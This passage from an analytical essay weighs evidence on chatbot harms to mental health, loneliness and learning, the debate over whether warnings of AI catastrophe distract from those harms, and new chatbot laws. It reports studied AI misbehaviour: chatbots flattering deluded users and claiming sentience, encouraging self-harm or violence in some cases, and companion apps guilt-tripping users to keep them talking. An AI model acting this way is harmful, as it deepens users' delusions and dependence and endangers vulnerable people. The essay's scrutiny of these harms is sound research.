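| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The final column assumes that the shares stayed the same for a year. Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. NPR (2026) used the same data to estimate that more than a million people discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT each week. The number over a year must be higher, because different people are in crisis at different times.

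These are counts of people in trouble. They would be just as high if ChatGPT had given every one of those people excellent advice.

OpenAI's tools also make mistakes. The company points out that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 500 users in a million are planning suicide, and that a detector catches 90% of them, or 450. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, such as a novelist working on a sad chapter, that adds about 1,000 people. The detector would then flag 0.145% of users, very close to OpenAI's figure, but fewer than a third of those flagged would be planning suicide. I invented these error rates, so the true share could be quite different.

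Errors in the other direction are just as possible, because many people who are planning suicide never say so explicitly.

OpenAI says the GPT-5 update it announced with these figures gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide. The clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

### The base-rate problem

Any product with a billion users will have many who are suicidal, psychotic or desperately lonely, even if it does them no harm. The rate at which something would happen anyway, called its base rate, is easy to forget when reading about a particular death.

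Suppose that 10 people in every 100,000 kill themselves each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. If chatbots had no effect, there would be 100,000 suicides a year among a billion chatbot users, or about 1,900 a week. Suppose also that one in ten of the people who died had told a chatbot about their despair. The table compares the case where chatbots have no effect with two others, in which they slightly raise or lower the number of suicides.

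| Effect of chatbots on suicide | Deaths a year | Deaths after a conversation about despair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% more | 101,000 | 10,100 |
| 1% fewer | 99,000 | 9,900 |

A 1% rise would mean a thousand extra deaths every year, which would be a terrible record for any product, and a 1% fall would mean a thousand fewer. Yet a journalist looking for people who died after confiding in a chatbot would find about 10,000 whether deaths rose, fell or stayed the same. The journalist would also be unlikely to hear about the people a chatbot had helped, since their families have no reason to search the logs.

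Comparing users with non-users doesn't by itself show how much harm chatbots do. A man whose marriage has just ended may start talking to a chatbot every night because he is miserable. He would be unhappier than the average non-user even if the chatbot helped him a little.

If a chatbot explains a method of suicide to a boy who has said he wants to die, its maker has failed him, whatever happens to the total number of suicides. But such cases, however awful, can't show whether that number has gone up or down.

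### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

The two best-known cases involve American teenagers who killed themselves. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, used ChatGPT. Their families allege that the chatbots contributed to their deaths. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven further lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The Russian-language article *Исследование* (2026) reports that the Setzer case was settled on undisclosed terms. The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

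In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Because that figure is an average, some teenagers could still be spending hours a day on it.

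The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst, shows how hard it is to judge whether a chatbot caused harm, even when the facts are fairly clear. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them, who could have got her help, or she might have told nobody. If she would have told someone, a chatbot could do grave harm while answering every message kindly, because it is easier to talk to than a person who could intervene.

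### Delusions in medical records

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched patients' notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT", then read those of patients with psychosis. Of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there, 28 (0.013%) had psychosis linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

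In 18 of the 28 people, the chatbot had reinforced ideas that were already distorted, and in six the delusion was about the chatbot itself. In one, it helped build a harmful story. Only three seem to have been well before the chatbot set off their symptoms, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). About 61% of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people at that stage are vulnerable because they are eager for an explanation of what is happening to them, and a chatbot will always supply one.

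The researchers found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. People with psychosis have long built their delusions out of the technology around them. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. A delusion about ChatGPT therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it.

The 0.013% is a poor guide to the risk of using a chatbot. Nobody knows how many of the 215,712 patients used one, and the records would miss cases where doctors never asked about it. The study also comes from a single hospital system, and its method of rating cases has not been clinically validated. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, the model later notorious for flattery. That fits the theory that flattery feeds delusions, but more than half of the study period also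 fell after the release, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in that time.

Danish researchers found a larger share with a broader search, which included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. They screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and identified 38 (about 0.07%) whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, believes we are "only seeing the tip of the iceberg", though he accepts that the study doesn't prove that chatbots caused the harm. He also thinks notes about chatbot use rose partly because staff became more aware of chatbots.

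Clinicians' impressions conflict. The Vanderbilt team began its study after noticing more patients with delusions involving AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

Case reports give more detail but rarely isolate the chatbot's effect. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that such evidence can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that it does.

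### What happens in the conversations

Chat logs can't establish cause either, but they show what chatbots tell people who are losing touch with reality. Moore and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label each of the 391,562 messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% of messages, they told the user that he or his ideas had grand significance. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

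Moore and colleagues checked the most serious messages by hand and found 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. It did worse when users expressed violent thoughts. The researchers report that it encouraged these thoughts 17% of the time in one place and a third of the time in another, so the exact rate is uncertain. In one case, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wanted to kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

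These rates describe 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so they can't be applied to ordinary users. The labels also matched the human majority only about 78% of the time. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but a person in love would probably have kept talking anyway.

Newer models haven't eliminated the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviour typical of such spirals. In JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, clinicians blindly rated how three versions of ChatGPT answered prompts containing psychotic symptoms. All three often answered inappropriately or only partly appropriately. GPT-5 did better than the free product, which matters because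 people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so to use the free one.

### Loneliness and dependence

Many more people use chatbots for company than ever become psychotic. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship. Loneliness is also much easier than suicide to study by experiment, because researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot and measure how lonely they feel.

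Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and co-authors (2024) had people talk to one every day for a week and asked how lonely they felt before and after each session. Loneliness fell by about a fifth, which was more than people had expected. But it also fell over the week in the group without a chatbot, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. A week is too short to show how the chatbots affect friendships.

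*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), by Guingrich and Graziano, describes a longer trial that randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. People who thought of it as more humanlike reported more effect on their social lives, but the trial did not randomize that perception, so it may not have caused the difference. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive, though people assigned to use Replika may be quite different from those who seek it out.

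*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

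On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every participant used it and the season or holidays might explain both. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for later events. For example, a quarrel with a best friend in the second week could make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to ChatGPT more.

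The randomised comparisons are more trustworthy, and their results are rather surprising. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. Among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. A parent who worries only about emotional conversations might therefore overlook a son's dependence on ChatGPT for other things.

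Both voices initially seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. These comparisons control for time spent, although people spent about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and just over four with text. If a voice does harm partly by keeping people talking, controlling for time hides some of that harm.

Nobody in the trial resembled the users psychiatrists worry about most. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, the heaviest user averaged 28, and nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot. Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot for five hours a day would be unethical, so evidence about such heavy use will probably remain observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*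 (2025) cites a study that found lower well-being among intensive users who confided often, particularly those with little support offline. Such people are the most likely to want a companion chatbot and may also be the most harmed by one.

Some companies make it harder to end a conversation. An audit of six major companion apps found that five used manipulative replies when people said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty, and that these replies kept people talking longer. It is much harder to show that the longer conversations hurt anyone, but it is also hard to think of an innocent reason for making a lonely person feel guilty about leaving.

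### Flattery and judgement

Experiments have measured the effect of flattery more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one experiment, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that disagreed more readily. Those who used the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

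This is good evidence of causation, because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot. The effect also applies to ordinary people having ordinary arguments, who vastly outnumber those with delusions. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended just after a conversation, and someone who refuses to apologise then may change their mind a few days later. The study also compared two chatbots with each other, rather than with no chatbot. Someone without a chatbot might have talked to a friend about the quarrel, and friends often take our side too.

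### Learning with a chatbot

Ghosh and colleagues warn that people who rely on chatbots get less practice at thinking. The best-known test of this is *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In mathematics lessons, students practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes.

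Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the book group on the practice problems, and those with the tutoring version did 127% better. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than the book group, apparently because they had used the chatbot to get answers and so learned less. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the book group.

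The trial measured how well students learned new material over a few lessons, so it can't show whether adults lose skills they already have or whether a generation of students will end up worse at mathematics. But it shows that the same model can hinder learning or leave it roughly unharmed, depending on how the software around it responds to a question. In a smaller trial at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. A school that bans chatbots would prevent the harm Bastani and colleagues found but also lose any such benefit.

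### Reliance in ordinary conversations

Experiments can show how a chatbot affects a few hundred people, but not how often those effects occur among millions. Anthropic tried to measure this in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used automated tools to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. For example, a man might ask whether his wife is manipulating him, get a confident answer even though Claude has never met her, and send her a message that Claude wrote.

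Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer the flattering chatbot.

The word "potential" matters because the researchers could see only the conversation. They usually couldn't tell whether the man sent the message, regretted it, or would have written something worse himself. Claude's users may also differ from those of ChatGPT or Character.AI.

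### Chatbots that help

Some people benefit from chatbots. The Danish researchers found patients who used one to understand their symptoms or feel less alone, as well as patients it seemed to have harmed. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health. Many people can't afford a therapist or would have to wait months for one.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to use Therabot, developed by researchers at Dartmouth College, or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more among those who used Therabot. This supports using a purpose-built chatbot while staff monitor the conversations, but it is much weaker evidence for confiding in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody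 monitors.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they are getting nothing, while those with the chatbot get attention and a reason to hope. Ordinary therapy would be a harder test, though the waiting list may be the fairer comparison for someone who can't get therapy. Østergaard says he is unimpressed by the trials so far and sceptical about replacing a trained therapist with a chatbot.

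Other studies compare single replies. In one that Moore and colleagues describe, people struggled to tell a therapist's answers from a chatbot's and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because people like being agreed with so much. Therapists sometimes have to tell patients things they don't want to hear, and a reader scoring one such reply for empathy may give it a lower score.

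### Deaths and injuries nobody has counted

The evidence is strongest for the milder harms. Randomised experiments have shown that a flattering chatbot can make people surer they are right in a quarrel and that an ordinary chatbot can impair learning, but also that chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. The evidence on dependence among heavy users is mainly correlational, and the evidence on psychosis comes from case reports and searches of medical records. The claims that chatbots caused Setzer's and Raine's deaths remain allegations.

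Nobody has measured whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides, psychotic episodes or lonely people in any country. The effect could be large enough to matter and still be hard to detect. In a country with 5,000 suicides a year, a 1% change caused by chatbots would mean 50 more or fewer deaths, and the total can easily change by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

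The claim about harm from ordinary chatbot use therefore remains unproven, but it hasn't been ruled out. People who make it can cite grave failures in particular conversations, a plausible way that flattery could make delusions worse, and an enormous number of users. But they have no estimate of the total harm to compare with the damage from other uses of AI, let alone with the risk of a catastrophe. AI companies hold much of the information needed to make one. Moore and colleagues ask them to give independent researchers anonymised records of conversations that went wrong, including borderline cases in which nobody reported any harm.

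## Whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from chatbot harm

If more researchers had studied chatbot harm, some of those missing figures might exist by now. Many critics partly blame people who warn of catastrophe, because they think the warnings draw attention, money and talent away from harms that are already happening. El Louadi adds that people who fear an apocalypse may accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting it.

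Talk of catastrophe takes attention from chatbot harm only if chatbot harm would have received more attention had catastrophe received less. Neglect of chatbot harm doesn't prove this on its own, because the neglect could have other causes. People on both sides have mostly asserted their answer without checking it.

### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the complaint from the press, including a 2023 editorial in Nature, and combined them into what they call the Distraction Argument:

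1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

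They find these claims largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which matters more here than it did for the Argument from Human Frailty, because critics count the institute's pause letter among the distractions.

Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply, since it excited investors and the rapid progress that followed made people worry about extinction. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. That is possible, but most people who invest in a chatbot company hope it will sell more chatbots.

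AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. AI executives' influence probably comes from their money and position. Academics, politicians and charities also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk from AI, published in May 2023.

The paper's evidence on corporate framing is weak. It cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable". His comment shows how a company reacts to an embarrassment, but it is little evidence of what its lobbyists tell legislators. A better argument is that frightening people about future AI is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to want more of it.

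The evidence on politicians is stronger. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. The Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. New York's chatbot law and the eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI, which both came later, also suggest that politicians are paying attention to present harms. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, however, did concentrate on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits give warming priority over local air pollution.

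They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and a rule prompted by one risk may reduce another. But they accept that some distraction could occur. For example, someone worried about present harm might want developers to focus on removing bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do nothing to reduce the larger danger.

Their overall conclusion relies on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady while existential risk was in the news, and that organisations working on those harms were still raising money. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than twice its 2021 grant.

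This counts against the crudest version of the claim, that talk of extinction takes all the attention from other concerns. A critic can still reply that present harms would have gained more without the competition. Suppose that funding for work on present harms doubled from $10 million to $20 million, but would have reached $30 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. No record would show the missing $10 million. The actual grants also went mostly to groups concerned with bias and inequality, and few people were working on companion chatbots in 2023.

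### An experiment on public concern

Experiments can supply the comparison missing from trends. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

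The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One read five headlines, each with the opening of its article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

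Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
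| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

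A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

If the critics were right about public opinion, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. They rose in six cases and fell in one, but only the rise in the first experiment was statistically clear.

 

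The one fall fits El Louadi's "inevitable price", since someone who has just read about extinction may think that losing a job matters less. But the effect disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Judging by the published figures, the third experiment could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not one of 0.42.

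Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. This statement is more cautious than the paper's title and closer to what the experiments can support.

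The immediate harms in the study were ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so it didn't test concern about suicidal teenagers or dependence on companion chatbots. By 2024 the control group had also seen a year of headlines about extinction, so reading five more may not have made much difference. The rating scales let people say they were very worried about every risk, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose. Survey answers also don't show how talk of catastrophe affects budgets, laws or researchers' careers.

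*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

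Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself but has since said he was wrong. He changed his mind before the experiments appeared. He doesn't think the argument holds for campaigners and policy either, because people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they don't much like working together.

### Which warnings move people

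Talk of extinction may interest the public too little to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

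Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents. The researchers say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The mental health theme also did poorly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about neutral. Campaigners can't assume every chatbot harm will stir the public, since a child in danger seems to do so far more reliably than an adult with delusions.

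The method makes people choose between messages, so it tests competition better than separate ratings do. But it measures only which message people prefer. People can prefer one message to 17 others without being persuaded to write to a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

Search data show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between August 2021 and September 2025, even around the British summit. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when particular deaths were in the news, most of all when Adam Raine's was reported in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and a limited guide to lasting concern.

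Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have distracted the public from chatbot deaths. But funders, officials and researchers don't base their priorities on what the public searches for on Google, and some of them take extinction far more seriously than the public does.

### What researchers study

The evidence that talk of catastrophe takes attention from chatbot harm is stronger in the case of research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias, declined.

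Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers and 16 university papers covered what the researchers call behavioural topics, including sycophancy and persuasion. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. They argue that alignment research and model testing grew out of fears about existential risk, and that OpenAI's early interest in how people used its systems gave way to a focus on catastrophe and profitable products. This history is plausible, but they didn't test it.

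Commercial incentives could explain much of the pattern without ideology. Alignment methods made chatbots follow instructions, which made them worth paying for, so a company would have funded that work even if nobody there feared extinction. A company also has little reason to publish proof that its product is addictive. But the universities had no chatbot to sell and still produced nothing on addiction, which counts against a purely commercial explanation, although they had less access to the data because the companies hold the conversations.

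The study ends in March 2025, before Raine's death and the scandal over GPT-4o. Anthropic later searched 1.5 million conversations for signs of distorted beliefs, the kind of work that Strauss and colleagues found missing.

Such work still appears to be rare. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on harm to thinking or mental health. Two were about addiction and none were about the loss of skills. More than 2,000 papers that year dealt with AI safety in some form, up from about 600 in 2022. If 1% of those 2,000 papers had instead been about such harm, the number of papers on it would have tripled.

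Of the topics Chalkidis and Søgaard counted, false information and discrimination, which are present harms, received the most attention. This seems to weaken the claim that talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms, but they didn't count loss of control as a topic, so their ranking can't show how much work went to it.

They offer five explanations for the neglect:

- Companies put first the risks that existing laws cover.
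- They also favour work that makes customers trust a product and feel comfortable with it.
- A slur or a violent image is easier to identify than a slow loss of skill.
- Researchers need to publish, and choose problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Universities follow the industry's lead, because it has the money, the computers and much of the talent.

Fear of catastrophe isn't on the list. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the list is based heavily on their own perception and isn't complete, so the omission is only weak evidence. But the third explanation is hard to dispute. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, whereas finding out whether it makes people lonelier takes months and hundreds of volunteers.

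AI ethics as a whole is still an active field. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 2,874 matched only their keywords for safety and 2,959 matched only those for ethics. Chatbot harm may fit neither field, since it doesn't involve a machine seizing power and usually doesn't involve discrimination.

The number of people working full-time on AI safety has grown too, by rough estimates from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Whether this growth took attention from chatbot harm depends on where those people would otherwise have worked. A physicist who changes career because she fears extinction would probably have stayed in physics, while a psychologist who studies how models deceive people might well have studied companion chatbots. Similarly, a donor who gives to alignment out of fear for humanity's survival might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics.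 A company's safety team, however, has a fixed number of staff, so time spent on one problem is unavailable for others. If displacement happens, it is most likely to happen inside these teams, where outsiders can't see it.

### The charge that warnings sped up the race

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that artificial general intelligence was imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says that by describing language models as the turning point in history, they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology.

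Marcus's example is a quarrel between Anthropic and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which signed what Marcus considers a weak contract full of loopholes. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive partly because he had heard that this technology would change everything.

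Marcus also makes the usual argument that cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography get too little notice because "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention". But he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years wouldn't be long to prepare. He disagrees with people who say the danger is nearly here. The list of failings he uses to show that they oversold the technology dates from the summer of 2025, so it is poor evidence about current models.

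The claim that talk of catastrophe sped up AI development is hard to test, because hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT would have impressed investors and generals without any such talk. Marcus could have used the stronger example that people who feared dangerous AI helped to found both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the leaders of the AI race. If fear of catastrophe did speed up development, it may have made chatbots more harmful without distracting anyone, by giving companies a reason to release them before testing them properly.

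The usual reply to all forms of the distraction charge is that the two concerns support each other. Learning about a new danger from AI doesn't normally make the known ones seem less serious. Many of the remedies also overlap. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could help both with a chatbot that encourages suicide and with an agent that escapes control.

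This is convincing for laws of that general kind. It is less convincing where a fixed budget has to be divided, or where a quick fix for today's models wouldn't work on stronger ones. The two camps can also waste attention that either could have used by attacking each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and attempts to work on shared problems, and they favour the last.

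### Whether chatbots crowd out catastrophe

Attention to chatbot harm could also distract from catastrophic risk. A government that has passed a popular law on children's chatbots may feel that it has dealt with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that public pressure over everyday harms could lead only to "shallow interventions", such as age restrictions or symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving regulators the staff or powers to handle anything worse. They add that opponents might dismiss such campaigns as moral panic and use them to discredit regulation in general.

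They present this as a risk but have no measurements of it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms, so the design could shed light on the question, but their article reports only the effects of the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi's main result doesn't establish the reverse, because warnings about extinction might not change concern about jobs even if warnings about jobs made extinction seem far-fetched.

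Newsom's decisions in 2024 may not be a case of one concern crowding out another. He signed bills on present harms, including deepfakes, and vetoed the one on catastrophe. But he objected that the vetoed bill could burden California's companies and that it overlooked smaller models, which might prove just as dangerous. Neither objection depends on the deepfake bills, so he might have vetoed it without them.

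Attention to chatbot harm may increase attention to catastrophe rather than compete with it. When searches for "AI suicide" soared in August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly, and Trippenbach and colleagues think the two increases were connected. Some people who looked for news of a boy's death may have gone on to read about human extinction.

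## What restrictions on chatbots can and cannot do

The remedy claim, that restricting use does more good than alignment research, is appealing in large part because a legislature can choose when a restriction begins, while nobody can say when alignment research will produce a result. But some recent laws require companies to control what a chatbot says, and companies can comply only as far as they know how to do that.

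A restriction can limit who may use a chatbot, for what purpose, with which features, or what the chatbot may say.

In October 2025, before any law required it to, Character.AI announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. It capped their use at two hours a day in the meantime.

Illinois has banned the use of chatbots for one purpose, therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to patients in their place. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

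A new California law, SB 1119, will restrict companion chatbot features for users under 18 from July 2027. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must by default turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, stop it from sending notifications, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

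New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, mainly restricts what a chatbot may say to a minor. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| What the rule limits | Example | What the company has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use a chatbot | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | Its users' accounts |
| Purpose | Illinois's ban on AI therapy | The services it sells |
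| Features | California's default limits on memory and time | The software around the model |
| What the chatbot may say | New York's ban on flattering minors | The model's behaviour |

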